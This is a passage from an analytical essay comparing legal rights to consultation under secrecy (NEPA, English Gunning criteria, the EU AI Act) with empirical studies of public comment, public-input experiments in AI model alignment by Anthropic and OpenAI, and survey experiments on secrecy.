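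However, Rehnquist distinguished NEPA's two purposes, which are to make officials consider the environment before they act and to inform the public. Secrecy can defeat the second without removing the first. He wrote that if the Navy proposed to store nuclear weapons at West Loch, Defense Department regulations could fairly be read to require an impact statement "solely for internal purposes".

The campaigners couldn't find out whether the Navy had met this duty. It applied only if the Navy proposed to store nuclear weapons in a building, not if the building was merely capable of holding them. Whether such a proposal existed was secret, so Rehnquist concluded that the Navy's compliance was "beyond judicial scrutiny". In *Laine v. Weinberger* (1982), published in Environmental Law Reporter, a federal judge in California applied the same reasoning to another naval weapons depot.

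Justice Harry Blackmun, joined by Justice William Brennan, agreed with the result but thought the majority had understated the Navy's duties. He wrote that NEPA has no exception for classified proposals and that the military must release whatever unclassified material it can separate. He cited Defense Department regulations under which officials were to put secret material in annexes where feasible, so that the public could read the rest.

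An internal review could still do some good, since it might persuade the Navy to move a magazine away from a runway. But the public would have to trust the Navy's word that it had done the review, which is Sagar's objection to secret oversight. The hypothetical statement required by the appeal court would have let residents discuss the nearby airfields without learning what was in the magazines. The Supreme Court rejected that requirement because Congress hadn't provided for it, so Congress could still require such statements by statute, for nuclear depots or for AI models.

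Environmental review became weaker in 2025. That spring the Council on Environmental Quality, the White House body that oversees NEPA, withdrew its regulations, including one that Blackmun had cited in support of releasing the unclassified parts of a statement. The Defense Department and other agencies then issued new procedures, several of which made public comment on a draft statement optional. NEPA itself still requires an agency to ask for comments when it announces that it will prepare a statement.

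In May 2025 the Supreme Court also told judges to defer heavily to agencies about what an environmental review should cover. That case, *Seven County Infrastructure Coalition v. Eagle County*, concerned an 88-mile railway in Utah and involved no military secrets. NEPA still makes disclosure subject to FOIA, so *Weinberger* is still good law, but challengers now have fewer regulations to rely on and face more deferential judges.

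### Fair consultation in Britain

English courts enforce four standards for a fair consultation, called the Gunning criteria after a 1985 case about school closures in Brent, London. Officials must consult while their proposals are still at a formative stage. They must explain their reasons well enough for people to understand the proposals and respond intelligently, and allow enough time for them to do so. They must then conscientiously take the responses into account.

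The UK Supreme Court endorsed these criteria in *R (on the application of Moseley) v London Borough of Haringey* (2014). Central government had cut councils' funding for council tax relief for poorer residents. Haringey proposed to pass the cut on to recipients, and sent its consultation document to 36,000 households. The document implied that the council had no alternative, and didn't mention raising council tax, cutting services or using its £76.8 million in reserves. The court held the consultation unlawful because people couldn't respond sensibly without some idea of these options and why the council had rejected them.

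The *Moseley* judgment quotes an earlier ruling that, to consult fairly, an authority must tell people enough to respond intelligently but needn't disclose all the advice it received. A British government could therefore keep its tests secret and still hold a fair consultation on a general AI threshold, provided it published the proposed threshold and explained the reasons for it.

These standards apply only if officials consult. Lord Reed said in *Moseley* that the common law imposes no general duty to consult people whom a measure may affect. The duty must come from a statute, a promise, an established practice, or some other interest strong enough to create a legitimate expectation. When the government pleads national security, judges have often ruled that the duty never arose or no longer applied, so they haven't had to decide whether a consultation was fair.

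The leading case is the House of Lords' *In re the Council of Civil Service Unions and others* (1984), about the signals-intelligence agency GCHQ. Margaret Thatcher's government banned GCHQ staff from belonging to national trade unions without consulting them. Since 1947, the agency had always consulted staff on important changes to their conditions, and Lord Fraser accepted that this would normally have entitled them to consultation. But staff had taken industrial action seven times between 1979 and 1981, and the government said that consulting the unions risked provoking more disruption.

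The judges accepted that national security was the government's real reason for not consulting the unions, although the government hadn't argued this clearly until the Court of Appeal and the unions called it an afterthought. The judges did require evidence, and relied on a sworn statement by the cabinet secretary. Lord Fraser pointed to a wartime case from 1916, in which the Crown lost its claim to a cargo of copper because it hadn't proved that the country urgently needed it. So the government must support a national security claim with some evidence, but once it has, judges rarely second-guess it.

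In 2025 the home secretary banned the protest group Palestine Action under terrorism law without first hearing from it. In *R (Huda Ammori) v Secretary of State for the Home Department* (2026), the High Court rejected the complaint about consultation but found the ban unlawful on other grounds. In *Ammori v SSHD* (Courts and Tribunals Judiciary, 2026), the Court of Appeal reversed the finding that the ban was unlawful. It also held that the Terrorism Act 2000 impliedly excludes any duty to consult a group before banning it, partly because the Act provides a way to challenge a ban afterwards.

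Public Law for Everyone's *The High Court's judgment in the Palestine Action case* (2026) had criticised the lower court's reasoning on consultation. It accepted that consulting some organisations would be impractical, or that officials might be unable to show them the evidence, but didn't see why this should remove the duty to consult in every case. This is a good objection to a blanket rule, but the Court of Appeal answered that Parliament had chosen such a rule.

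Secret documents can also cause problems when a consultation does take place. Residents near the proposed Chinese embassy in London took part in a public inquiry in 2025, and the government granted planning permission in January 2026. Solicitors Journal's *High Court dismisses challenge to Chinese embassy planning permission at Royal Mint* reports that objectors never saw China's security statement or the local planning authority's assessment of the damage a bomb might do to their homes. About 40 drawings also left the purpose of some rooms blank.

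The High Court (2026) dismissed the residents' claims on 31 July. It found that the missing documents hadn't materially harmed their case, because public reports had summarised them and the residents' own expert had raised much the same concerns about a blast. An outside expert could examine the site and nearby buildings without the secret assessment, but nobody can examine an unreleased AI model without access to it.

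### The European Union's AI Act

The EU's *AI Act* (2024) contains a national security exclusion and a duty of confidentiality. Article 2(3) exempts AI systems used exclusively for military, defence or national security purposes, whether a government or a company operates them. A company that also sells the same system for civilian use must therefore still follow the Act for that use.

Article 78 covers information that regulators collect under the Act. The European Commission, national authorities and others who apply the law must protect trade secrets, source code and national security interests. They may ask only for data they strictly need. A regulator can therefore learn things about a model that the public can't.

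People can still request the Commission's documents under a separate 2001 regulation. It protects commercial interests unless there is an overriding public interest in disclosure, a balancing test that FOIA's Exemption 4 lacks. The regulation has no such override for public security or defence.

The AI Act allows civil-society groups and academics to contribute to the codes of practice that explain how developers of general-purpose models may meet their obligations. But they have no right to comment on a developer's confidential safety evidence before it releases a model.

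### Voluntary agreements and private companies

Most of these rights depend on a public body using legal power. When a laboratory agrees to let a government test its model, the agency may not need a new rule, so it may not have to hold a comment period. If the agreement is a contract, section 553 also exempts it. A member of the public would also struggle to challenge the arrangement in court, because the company can leave and the agency may not have ordered anything.

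FOIA still applies to records the agency holds, but a promise of confidentiality strengthens the case for withholding them under Exemption 4. FOIA generally does not cover records that stay with the company. In *Forsham v. Harris* (1980), the Supreme Court held that a private research group's data were not agency records, even though an agency had funded the research, because the agency had never obtained the data. An agency that inspects a model on the company's computers and takes few notes may therefore have few records to disclose.

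The main argument for voluntary agreements is that companies may share evidence sooner and more freely. That could improve safety, but the agreements also let a government influence important decisions without following the procedures that normally apply when it uses its power.

A company acting alone owes the public no general duty to consult. Its directors answer mainly to the company and its shareholders. Some laws require AI developers to publish safety documents, but a duty to publish doesn't oblige a company to ask for opinions or respond to them. Anthropic is a public benefit corporation, a type of company whose directors must balance shareholders' interests against a stated public purpose. It is incorporated in Delaware, where only shareholders with a large enough stake can sue to enforce that balance, so a neighbour or customer worried about a model cannot.

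### Having a right and changing a decision

These laws establish who is entitled to information or a hearing, but a person can enforce that right without changing the outcome. In *Moseley*, the residents won a ruling that Haringey had consulted unlawfully, but the Supreme Court refused to order a fresh consultation because the tax scheme would have been running for two years and the council had no plans to revise it.

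The unlawful consultation had already had some effect. Haringey's draft protected only pensioners from the cut, while the final scheme also protected disabled people. The report to councillors listed the consultation responses as one reason. Other considerations contributed, but by the standards used for other cases here, this is fairly good evidence that consultation changed a general rule.

In the embassy case, the residents had a hearing but still couldn't see the full plans. CNA's *UK court dismisses challenge against new Chinese embassy in London* reports that the Daily Telegraph said it had obtained unredacted plans showing a "concealed chamber" near sensitive communications cables. If the newspaper was right, the public learned more from an unauthorised disclosure than the residents could by law, though the embassy kept its planning permission.

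## Statistical studies of how far public comment changes decisions

Research on open rulemaking gives a rough upper limit on what formal consultation could achieve in secret. If officials rarely change a rule after hearing from people who have read the draft and the evidence, they are even less likely to change one that outsiders are not allowed to read. Most of this research is about American rules, because agencies publish the proposal, the comments and the final version, so anyone can compare them.

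### Business and wealth in American rulemaking

*A Bias Towards Business?* (Yackee and Yackee, 2006) compared what commenters asked for with what the final rules contained, using more than 30 federal rules and almost 1,700 comments from 1994 to 2001. Only business commenters had an important influence on the final rules, and their influence grew as their share of the comments rose.

With so few rules studied, one or two unusual cases could substantially affect the result. It is also hard to tell whether comments persuaded an agency, because firms that asked it to relax a rule will look influential even if it already planned to do so.

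*Inequality in Administrative Democracy*, the largest later study, deals with the first of these problems. Carpenter and colleagues collected over 260,000 comments on the rules implementing the Dodd-Frank Act, which Congress passed after the 2008 financial crisis. They identified more than 6,000 organisations in these comments and measured each one's wealth, how often it took part, how sophisticated its comments were, and how far it succeeded in changing the content of rules. Wealthier organisations took part more often and had more success.

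This is strong evidence of a pattern in finance, where commenters are richer and better advised than in most fields, but it doesn't establish why the pattern exists. A rich bank may write better comments, or it may know which requests the agency will accept and make only those. *Honest Brokers in AI Regulation* (Tran, Gueorguieva and colleagues, 2026) points out that Carpenter himself has argued that a rule can match one group's wishes without that group having captured the agency.

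Some evidence is more encouraging. According to *When Will They Listen?*, a paper from the Mercatus Center, a think tank, agencies made changes on 42% of the issues that commenters raised about rules with large economic effects. But requests to change the policy succeeded significantly less often than requests to clarify the wording, which succeeded more than half the time. Counting both kinds of change equally will make consultation look more powerful than it is.

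An agency's own account of its responsiveness can mislead in the same way. Love examined each citation of a comment in 854 federal rules issued between 2017 and 2023. According to Tran and colleagues' summary, about two-thirds of these citations came with no change to the binding text, and agencies often cited and then rejected comments from well-resourced groups. Love attributes this to agencies wanting a record that will survive in court. This fits the legal duty to consider significant objections, which an agency can usually meet by answering them without changing the rule.

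### Mass comment campaigns

Campaign groups often ask their supporters to send an agency the same short message. In 2015 the head of the Environmental Protection Agency (EPA) told the Senate that the agency had received over a million comments on a proposed water rule, and that 87.1% of them supported it. The final rule matched what most commenters wanted, but the EPA had proposed it, so the commenters may have been agreeing with a decision the agency had largely made.

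In *Lost in the Flood?*, Balla, Beck and colleagues compared 1,049 mass comment campaigns with a sample of 417 comments from companies and other organisations. The campaigns addressed 22 significant EPA rules from 2012 to the end of the Obama administration. The researchers measured attention by counting how often the EPA mentioned each comment in its written replies. To measure results, they recorded whether each final rule had become stricter, become more lenient or stayed the same in five respects, such as its deadlines and the number of businesses it covered. They then compared these outcomes with what each commenter had requested.

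| | Organisations' comments | Mass campaigns |
|---|---|---|
| Share that the EPA mentioned | 79% | 81% |
| Average number of mentions | 14 | 3 |
| Average share of respects in which the rule matched the request | 42% | 26% |

The EPA acknowledged about four in five campaigns but rarely did what they asked. Longer campaign messages did better than shorter ones, but the difference was too small to matter much in practice.

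The gap in the last row is uncertain. Businesses and others subject to the rules wrote 81% of the organisations' comments, while environmentalists and similar groups sponsored 68% of the campaigns. When Balla and colleagues controlled for this and other differences, the advantage of organisations' comments was no longer statistically significant in one of the three versions of their model. Whether a regulated company is behind a comment may therefore matter more than whether the comment is a form letter. Balla and colleagues also had to measure campaigns more crudely, because a message such as "make the rule stronger" doesn't specify a deadline or a list of factories. They do not claim that any comment caused a change.

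Comment campaigns sometimes appear to change decisions. In 2014 the Federal Communications Commission proposed letting internet providers charge websites for faster access, then dropped the idea after a huge number of objections. Balla and colleagues cite research that treats this as giving in to the campaigns. But President Obama had also publicly urged the commission to adopt stricter rules before it decided, so the campaigns can't be given all the credit, although they may have influenced him too.

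### Following each requirement separately

A long rule contains hundreds of requirements, and most commenters care about only a few. Fan and Yao (2026), in *Who Gets Heeded?*, therefore used AI models to extract the requirements from EPA rules, match them to comments, and follow each requirement from the proposal to the final version. They started with 70,075 comments on 36 rules from 2010 to 2022 and obtained 12,243 proposed requirements from 29 of the rules.

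The EPA revised or dropped 69.0% of the requirements that five or more commenters had addressed, compared with 51.5% of the rest. This gap does not clearly show that comments influenced the EPA. Among requirements within the same rule, the odds of revision were about 1.5 times as high for the much-discussed ones, but plausible values ranged from 0.83 to 2.87, which includes 1, the value that would mean no difference.

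An invented example shows how both results can be true. Suppose that one controversial rule has 100 requirements, 20 of which attract many comments, and the agency revises 80% of those 20 and 80% of the rest. A quieter rule also has 100 requirements, but only 5 attract many comments, and the agency revises 40% of each group. Comments made no difference in either rule. Yet a researcher who combined the two rules would find that the agency revised 18 of the 25 much-discussed requirements, or 72%, and only 102 of the other 175, or 58%. The difference appears because controversial rules attract more comments and change more, perhaps for unrelated reasons.

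Fan and Yao list several such reasons, including White House review, second thoughts among an agency's technical staff, legal deadlines and the threat of lawsuits. Commenters had addressed only 684 of the requirements, about 6%, so most revisions were to requirements nobody had commented on. Whether commenters supported or opposed a requirement didn't clearly matter either. The EPA revised 62.3% of the requirements with at least one opponent and 68.3% of those with at least one supporter.

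Because so much changes without comment, change alone is weak evidence of influence. *Only One-Third of Proposed Regulatory Obligations Survive to the Final Rule*, Andrew Leahey's post on the *Yale Journal on Regulation*'s blog, reports even more change. His figure may overstate how much the substance changes because, as Fan and Yao note, his method can count a rewritten sentence as a new requirement. In their own study, the EPA kept slightly under half of the requirements unchanged.

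Fan and Yao's result on organisations seems to contradict Yackee and Yackee. Fan and Yao looked at much-discussed requirements that the EPA had altered. Organisations had written most of the comments on 87% of the requirements where the EPA only tidied the wording, and on 57% of those where it changed what companies had to do. This evidence is weak, because Fan and Yao had to guess from the titles of comments which came from organisations, and a stricter guess left only four requirements where organisations had written most of the comments. More than half of all comments to the EPA consist only of an attached file, which is how many organisations submit them, and the study recovered text from just 1,634 attachments. It therefore probably missed some of the most detailed business comments.

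The case for broad business influence is therefore stronger than the case against it, but comments of any kind explain only a modest part of why rules change.

### Foreign policy and national security

Foreign policy is closer to the secret decisions at issue here. In *Who Influences U.S. Foreign Policy?*, Jacobs and Page (2005) used three decades of surveys of American officials, business leaders, experts, labour leaders and members of the public on economic, military and diplomatic policy. They tested whose opinions best predicted those of the officials. In some tests they used the other groups' opinions from an earlier survey, since influence has to come before its effect.

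Internationally minded business leaders had the strongest and most consistent influence, followed by experts, who might have taken their opinions from business. Labour had a smaller effect. The general public had considerably less influence than business or experts, except under particular conditions.

Jacobs and Page measured what officials told interviewers, which may differ from how those officials acted. A president might privately share business leaders' support for a war but decide against it because voters would be furious. The surveys would miss that influence. They also covered only subjects on which the public could give an opinion, which excluded classified programmes. But it would be odd if the public had more influence on classified programmes, given how little it had on the subjects it knew about.

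Michael Colaresi's book *Democracy Declassified* (2014) examines a different question, whether openness weakens a democracy's security. He had made the argument earlier in *A Boom with Review* (2012), using a new dataset on the institutions that hold national security officials to account in different democracies: freedom of information laws that cover security matters, legislatures with powers to investigate, and a free press. Colaresi calls this retrospective oversight, because a government can keep a secret while it matters but has to expect somebody to examine it afterwards.

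According to *Effective oversight of the CIA depends on Congress* (The Monkey Cage, 2014), Colaresi found that democracies with strong oversight won more of their foreign policy crises against non-democracies than democracies that left their executives free to keep secrets did. *Democracy, transparency, and secrecy in crisis* (Bell and Martinez Machain, 2018) adds that the democracies with strong oversight in his study also spent more on their armed forces. Colaresi explains both results by arguing that voters are more willing to support a secret policy if they expect to learn later whether officials abused their trust.

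This is a useful reply to officials who say oversight would make the country less safe, but it is much weaker evidence that the public changes secret decisions. Colaresi measured military spending and success in crises, and a government could do well in both while ignoring the public. Countries with strong oversight may also be richer or have better-run armies, which would help them win anyway.

Another possibility is that leaders who expect an inquiry avoid the crises they would probably lose. That would raise their success rate, and the expectation of an inquiry would have influenced their decisions. A record of only the crises that took place can't distinguish this from leaders being better at winning them.

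### Consultations on AI

Tran and colleagues examined the evidence that commenters supplied in response to 40 requests for comment on AI from 10 US federal agencies. They included only requests that had led to a government response, such as a report or guidance. Comments from businesses contained less evidence than other comments of the same length, while those from universities, government bodies and civil society groups cited more research and law. This is evidence against the common worry that companies win by overwhelming regulators with technical material.

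The study measured what commenters sent, not what agencies did with it, so it doesn't show that officials gave the better-sourced comments more weight. Companies may keep their best evidence as trade secrets or show it to officials in private, an explanation the study didn't test. Tran and colleagues also dropped attachments of less than two pages, which removed about three-quarters of the 13,698 comments they had collected. Individuals had written most of the comments removed. The researchers had to file a FOIA request for 146 comments that were not public.

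Comparing two drafts of a document helps show whether comments changed it. The US AI Safety Institute, the government testing centre that became the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) in June 2025, published a first draft of NIST AI 800-1 in July 2024 and a second in January 2025. The document is voluntary guidance for developers on managing the risk that somebody will misuse a powerful model. The second draft added an appendix on measuring misuse risk and two more that applied the guidance to cyberattacks and to chemical and biological weapons. It also put more emphasis on marginal risk, which is the danger a model adds to what people can already do with a search engine or an older model. It made clearer that developers could follow the guidance and still release open models, whose trained parameters anyone can download.

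The institute said that it made these changes in response to comments, and the order of events is consistent with that. But the changes could also have had other causes. Between the two drafts, its staff tested models from Anthropic and OpenAI, and they could have written much of the appendix on measurement from that experience. The Commerce Department also published a report favourable to open models within days of the first draft. Still, the comments probably had some effect, and this is the best American example of AI consultation changing a general rule, although no developer had to follow it.

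The 2025 *AI Action Plan* is much harder to assess. The White House asked for ideas in February, received about 10,000 comments and published the plan in July without first releasing a draft. OpenAI had asked for federal protection from state AI laws and for freedom to train models on copyrighted work. The plan directed agencies to consider a state's AI laws when awarding some federal money, which gave OpenAI part of the protection it wanted. Actors, musicians and other artists had objected to the copyright request, and the plan left copyright out.

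This was not necessarily a victory for the artists, because the White House may have left copyright to the courts, which were already hearing several cases about it. The artists had evidently not persuaded President Trump, who said at the plan's launch that AI companies couldn't be expected to pay for every article their models learned from.

In October 2025, Canada gave the public 30 days to comment on a new national AI strategy and received more than 11,000 responses. The government used AI models to help sort them and published a summary. It had also appointed an expert task force, which advised it over the same month. Civil society groups complained that the period was too short and the task force too close to industry, and ran their own consultation. The official summary is evidence that the government paid attention to the responses, but officials could have summarised objections accurately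 and still ignored them.

The European Union's code of practice for general-purpose AI went through three public drafts before the final version of July 2025. Independent experts led the drafting, and nearly 1,000 participants from companies, universities, governments and civil society could comment on each draft. The first draft, from November 2024, listed large-scale discrimination as a systemic risk, alongside cyberattacks, loss of human control and several others. In the third, from March 2025, the experts moved it to a list of risks that developers only had to consider, and rights groups objected.

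The final version requires developers to assess four named risks: chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons; loss of control; cyberattacks; and harmful manipulation. Discrimination is not named, but developers must also look for other systemic risks, including risks to fundamental rights, so the rights groups recovered a little of what they had lost.

Two campaign groups, Corporate Europe Observatory and LobbyControl, complained in 2025 that the companies had privileged access. Model developers could attend separate workshops with the experts writing the code, while other participants often had to post questions in an online tool and vote on which ones the experts should answer. Meeting the companies separately was reasonable, since they know how their models work and would have to follow the code. But it makes it harder to tell what influenced the code, because outsiders can't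 compare a conversation in a closed workshop with the next draft, as they can with a written comment.

In *Missing Persons* (2023), Susan Aaronson and Adam Zable studied national AI strategies, using data for 68 countries and the European Union. They examined whether governments had told their citizens about the strategies, consulted them, and responded to what they said. They concluded that governments were missing an opportunity to build trust because they didn't involve a broad enough cross-section of the public. The study relied on what governments had published, so it may have missed some changes that officials made after consultation but never explained. Those changes are unlikely to have increased trust, though, because citizens would have missed them too.

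### Unwritten comments and unpublished drafts

All these methods start from existing comments, so they cannot count the comments that secrecy prevented people from writing. Fan and Yao could match a comment to a requirement because the commenter had read the requirement. Nobody can write such a comment about the NSA's threshold for hacking ability, because the threshold is secret.

Suppose commenters on an open rule make 100 specific requests and the agency grants 30. On a similar rule with a secret threshold, they can make only 20 requests, all about procedure, and the agency grants 10. The commenters' success rate is higher on the second rule, at 50% rather than 30%, although they influenced far less of it. A high success rate may therefore mean only that the agency kept the important issues out of the consultation.

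Most of these studies also begin with the first published draft, and much of the lobbying happens before that. The Office of Information and Regulatory Affairs, a White House office, reviews significant rules before agencies publish them, and interest groups can request meetings with it. Simon Haeder and Susan Webb Yackee examined how rules changed during this review. *New Research Affirms That Corporate Interest Lobbying at OIRA Holds Sway*, a summary of their findings from the Center for Progressive Reform, reports that more lobbying was associated with more extensive changes, and that in key ways the process favoured business groups, which typically wanted weaker protections. The centre campaigns for stronger regulation and has long criticised the office, but the finding agrees with the evidence on written comments.

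Early influence can also help the public. An agency that expects opposition to a proposal may soften it before anyone outside sees it. A researcher who compares only the published versions will record no change. Similarly, a comparison that started with the signed text of the 2026 order on frontier AI models would miss the earlier cut in the review period, one of the changes that mattered most to the companies.

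## Experiments with public input and with secrecy

Studies of past rules can't easily separate the effect of public comments from everything else that changes a rule, whereas experimenters can change one thing and hold the rest constant. In some experiments, researchers have incorporated public opinion into an AI model or its rules. In others, they have told people that a government acted in secret and measured how they reacted.

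### Collective Constitutional AI

In 2023 Anthropic trained its Claude models on a "constitution", a list of principles compiled by its staff. It also worked with the Collective Intelligence Project, a nonprofit, to try using principles from members of the public instead. Anthropic's *Collective Constitutional AI* justified the experiment on the grounds that a few developers set the values of AI models and the public has little say.

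In *Collective Constitutional AI*, Huang, Liao and colleagues (2024) recruited 1,002 American adults through a survey company and matched the sample to the population by age, gender, income and region. The company's tools didn't let them match by race. They also screened out anyone unfamiliar with generative AI, because a pilot without this filter had produced poor data.

Participants used a modified version of Pol.is, the program behind vTaiwan. They voted on short statements about how a chatbot should behave, and generally had to cast 30 votes before adding statements of their own. The researchers supplied the first 21 statements, seven of them inspired by Anthropic's constitution. Participants contributed 1,127 statements and cast 38,252 votes.

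The researchers then removed duplicates, nonsense, abuse and anything irrelevant, which left 275 statements. For example, they counted "The AI should report illegal activity" as irrelevant because a constitution can't give a chatbot the means to report anything.

To choose among the rest, they used a measure called group-aware consensus. The program sorted participants into two groups that tended to vote alike, and scored each statement by multiplying the estimated chances that a member of each group would agree with it:

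score = P(agree, group 1) × P(agree, group 2)

If group 1 contains two-thirds of the participants, a statement supported by 95% of group 1 and 70% of group 2 has 87% support overall but scores only 0.67. A statement with 86% support in both groups has slightly less support overall but scores 0.74. The lowest score among statements included in the public constitution was 0.723, so only the second statement would be included.

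The researchers set that cut-off by taking the top statements until they had 95 distinct ideas, the number in Anthropic's constitution. They wanted the two documents to be similar enough for the same training method to work on both. This was sensible for an experiment, but it meant the company's document determined how many of the public's ideas were included.

*Alignment as Jurisprudence* (2026), a legal paper, raises the concern that the process is a kind of majority rule, in which the principles most participants chose would govern everybody. The scoring method partly addresses this concern, since either group can keep a statement out. But it protects only groups that the program detects. Thirty members of a small religion who vote like their neighbours on most statements would not be detected as a group, and could not block a statement that offended them. The same paper gives a good reason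 to use a constitution anyway, which is that people can read and debate written principles much more easily than the judgements of the paid raters whom developers otherwise rely on.

Next, the researchers merged similar statements and reworded them as instructions. "AI should be respectful" became "Choose the response that is most respectful".

The training method, Constitutional AI, has two stages. In the first, a model answers a provocative request, criticises its answer against a principle and rewrites it. The developers then train the model on the rewritten answers. In the second, the model produces pairs of answers, and an AI system picks the one in each pair that better fits a principle. The developers use those choices to build a scoring system, then train the model to give answers that score well.

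Huang and colleagues trained one model on the public's principles and another on Anthropic's, using the same data, settings and random seeds. Any difference between the models should therefore come from the principles.

| Test | Model trained on public principles | Model trained on Anthropic's principles |
|---|---|---|
| Knowledge and language questions | 72.3% correct | 72.4% correct |
| School mathematics | 85.6% correct | 85.2% correct |
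| Helpfulness, rated by people | 6 points | 8 points |
| Harmlessness, rated by people | 0 points | 22 points |

The ratings use the Elo scale from chess. The 22-point gap means raters would prefer the higher-scoring model about 53% of the time, and it was only just statistically significant. The paper's table calls this score "harmfulness", apparently by mistake. The gap in helpfulness was not significant.

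The public's model showed less social bias in all nine categories tested, with a comparatively large improvement on disability. The disability result fits the principles, since the public had asked for accessibility for disabled people and Anthropic's list had no specific principle on this. The public also put more weight on objectivity. When asked whether the moon landing was fake, the public's model explained at length why scientists believe it was real, while the other model refused to answer.

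This is good evidence that changing the principles changes the model, but weaker evidence that the model does what the public asked. Huang and colleagues had no direct measure of whether the model followed its constitution, and *C3AI* (2025), a paper on how to write such constitutions, noted that nobody had yet studied how closely a model follows a particular principle. Participants also didn't say which principle should take priority when two conflict, so that was left to the model.

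The experiment had at least one effect on a product. When Anthropic released its Claude 3 models in March 2024, it said it had added a principle on respect for disability rights, taken from this research. The change came after the consultation, and the company gave the public's input as its reason, so this counts as a change to a general rule, although a small one. Anthropic chose which of the public's ideas to adopt.

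### OpenAI's collective alignment study

OpenAI began by funding other people's experiments, offering ten grants of $100,000 in May 2023 for democratic ways of deciding how AI should behave. OpenAI's *Shaping artificial intelligence through collective intelligence* records a 2023 talk by Divya Siddarth and Saffron Huang, the founders of the Collective Intelligence Project, so the two companies drew on some of the same people.

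By 2025 OpenAI had a public document to consult on, the Model Spec, which sets out how the company wants its models to behave, including what they should refuse. For *Collective alignment* (August 2025), the company recruited about 1,000 people living in 19 countries, a third of them in the United States. Participants had to read English but could write in their own language.

Each participant reviewed between 5 and 20 requests to a chatbot without reading the Model Spec. The requests were chosen because reasonable people might disagree about the best reply. Participants ranked four possible replies to each request, explained their ranking, and scored or wrote criteria for a good answer.

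OpenAI then had an AI model rank the same replies according to the Model Spec, and found that people agreed with the model's rankings about 80% of the time. Agreement was high on honesty, fairness and objectivity. The disagreements were mostly about political content, sexual or graphic content, and criticism of pseudoscience and conspiracy theories.

If OpenAI calculated the 80% figure from pairs of replies, as its mention of "pairwise preferences" suggests, random ranking would agree with people about half the time. OpenAI also acknowledges that it had previously trained the ranking model on data about human preferences, so some of the agreement may come from that training rather than from the Model Spec. Having the same model rank the replies without the Model Spec would help to show how much.

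OpenAI tried two methods of turning disagreements into proposed rules. In one, an AI model looked for patterns in the disagreements, drafted changes to the Model Spec, and kept those that brought the ranking model into closer agreement with the participants. In the other, a researcher read the responses and drafted the changes, and an AI model checked them against the participants' written explanations. The researcher noticed some things that the automated method missed, such as how participants wanted a chatbot to handle indirect hints of suicidal intent. But OpenAI did not show participants the final proposals to ask whether it had understood them.

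Staff then reviewed the proposals internally, weighing them against safety policy, product changes already under way, and risks that the study couldn't measure. *Enterprise AI Analysis* (2025), a summary by the software vendor OwnYourAI, reproduces some of the results.

| Proposal | Result | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| State that models may write political content for a broad audience, even about a particular politician or party | Adopted | It clarified an existing rule |
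| Allow more political content tailored to particular people or groups | Not adopted | Risk of individual political targeting on a large scale |
| Allow erotica for consenting adults | Deferred | OpenAI already intended to allow it but wanted more research and safeguards |

The adopted change resembles the Mercatus Center paper's finding that, in federal rulemaking, agencies granted requests to clarify wording more readily than requests to change policy. If OpenAI eventually allows erotica, little of that decision should be credited to the study, because the company already intended to allow it before asking for public input.

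The refusal on political content was reasonable. A participant who sees one tailored message has little reason to object to it, but a company has to consider what happens if someone requests a million of them. LLMBase's *OpenAI Collective Alignment Model Spec Update* (2025) similarly argues that a brief ranking exercise gives people little chance to consider safety. A longer process could have explained the problem of scale to the participants and asked them again. Instead, OpenAI's staff decided the question in a review closed to outsiders.

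OpenAI also says it is less likely to accept changes to rules higher in the Model Spec's hierarchy, especially those at platform level, which users and developers can't override. Many of the rules against serious harm are at that level, so the public had the least influence over the part of the document that matters most for safety.

### The questions participants answered

Anthropic asked participants to "Help us pick rules for our AI Chatbot!", according to Anthropic's *Public constitution from the Collective Constitutional AI public input process* (2023). People could propose almost anything, but the moderators kept only statements that could work as principles for choosing between two replies. They would presumably have excluded a demand that Anthropic publish its safety tests before releasing a model, as they did the statement about reporting crimes.

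A later post on OpenAI's Alignment Blog lists the parts of the Model Spec that the 2025 requests covered. They include presenting different political opinions, expressing uncertainty, showing empathy, refusing politely, and avoiding erotica and gore. A few relate to safety, such as the rule against helping with targeted political manipulation.

Participants in both exercises judged a chatbot's manners, values and limits, and could read everything they needed to do so. They were not asked to set a danger threshold, decide whether to release a model, or interpret an unpublished test result.

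A laboratory could ask the public about thresholds without revealing secrets. It could describe a model that helps an amateur through a quarter of the steps of a cyberattack, then one that helps with half, and ask people at which point they would want the model withheld. The answers would depend heavily on how the laboratory described the danger, and participants would need much more time than they had for ranking replies. The company would still learn something about how much risk people will accept, which its engineers have no special authority to decide.

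### How much people punish secrecy

Survey experiments help to estimate one part of C, the cost of exposure in the earlier inequality: the disapproval that secrecy itself provokes.

Opinion polls make that disapproval look large. In a 2012 poll on stopping Iran from getting a nuclear weapon, more Americans supported open military action than covert action. But people may dislike covert action because they expect it to fail or to involve nasty methods. In *Why So Secretive?* (2020), the political scientist Rachel Myrick designed three experiments to separate the effect of secrecy from these other concerns.

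In each experiment, about 1,000 American adults read about two invented crises, one involving a brutal dictator and the other a civil war that might spread. In each crisis the US government helped one side, and Myrick varied whether it told the American public about the operation or kept it completely secret. Respondents rated the government's actions from 1 (strong disapproval) to 7 (strong approval), then rated them again after learning whether the operation had succeeded.

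| Experiment | Effect of secrecy before people knew the outcome | Effect of secrecy afterwards | Effect of success |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1. Ordinary secrecy | −0.60 | −0.16 | +1.20 |
| 2. As before, but some respondents read that over 80% of the public opposed interference | −0.57 | −0.29 | +1.21 |
| 3. Secrecy that military experts said would not affect the outcome | −0.89 | −0.55 | +1.19 |

People objected to secrecy, but they cared much more about whether the operation succeeded. Because respondents rated each operation twice, they might have given too much weight to the last thing they read. Myrick checked this with another 1,000 people who saw the outcome before giving a single rating, and the effect of secrecy was even smaller.

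In the first experiment, approval averaged about 4.2 for a secret operation that succeeded and about 3.2 for an open one that failed. By a rough calculation from these averages, if an open operation has a 50% chance of success, a secret one would need a chance of about 66% to earn the same expected approval, even if it were certain to be exposed. An official who believes that secrecy improves her chances by more than 16 percentage points has little to fear from this kind of disapproval.

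The second experiment suggests that a clear public position may not raise C. Public opposition lowered approval by about 0.3 points before people knew the outcome, but secrecy did not reduce approval significantly more when the public was opposed. Myrick did not test what happens when a government breaks an explicit promise, which might well anger people more than ignoring a poll does.

The third experiment suggests that people care about the reason for a secret. In *Public Reactions to Secret Negotiations in International Politics*, Myrick (2023) gave Americans different reasons for negotiating in secret and found something similar. They were more tolerant of secrecy when the talks involved sensitive information or when secrecy made agreement more likely, and less tolerant when the government wanted to avoid criticism at home. Requiring officials to state their reasons could therefore discourage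 secrecy for bad reasons, if someone can check whether the stated reason is the real one.

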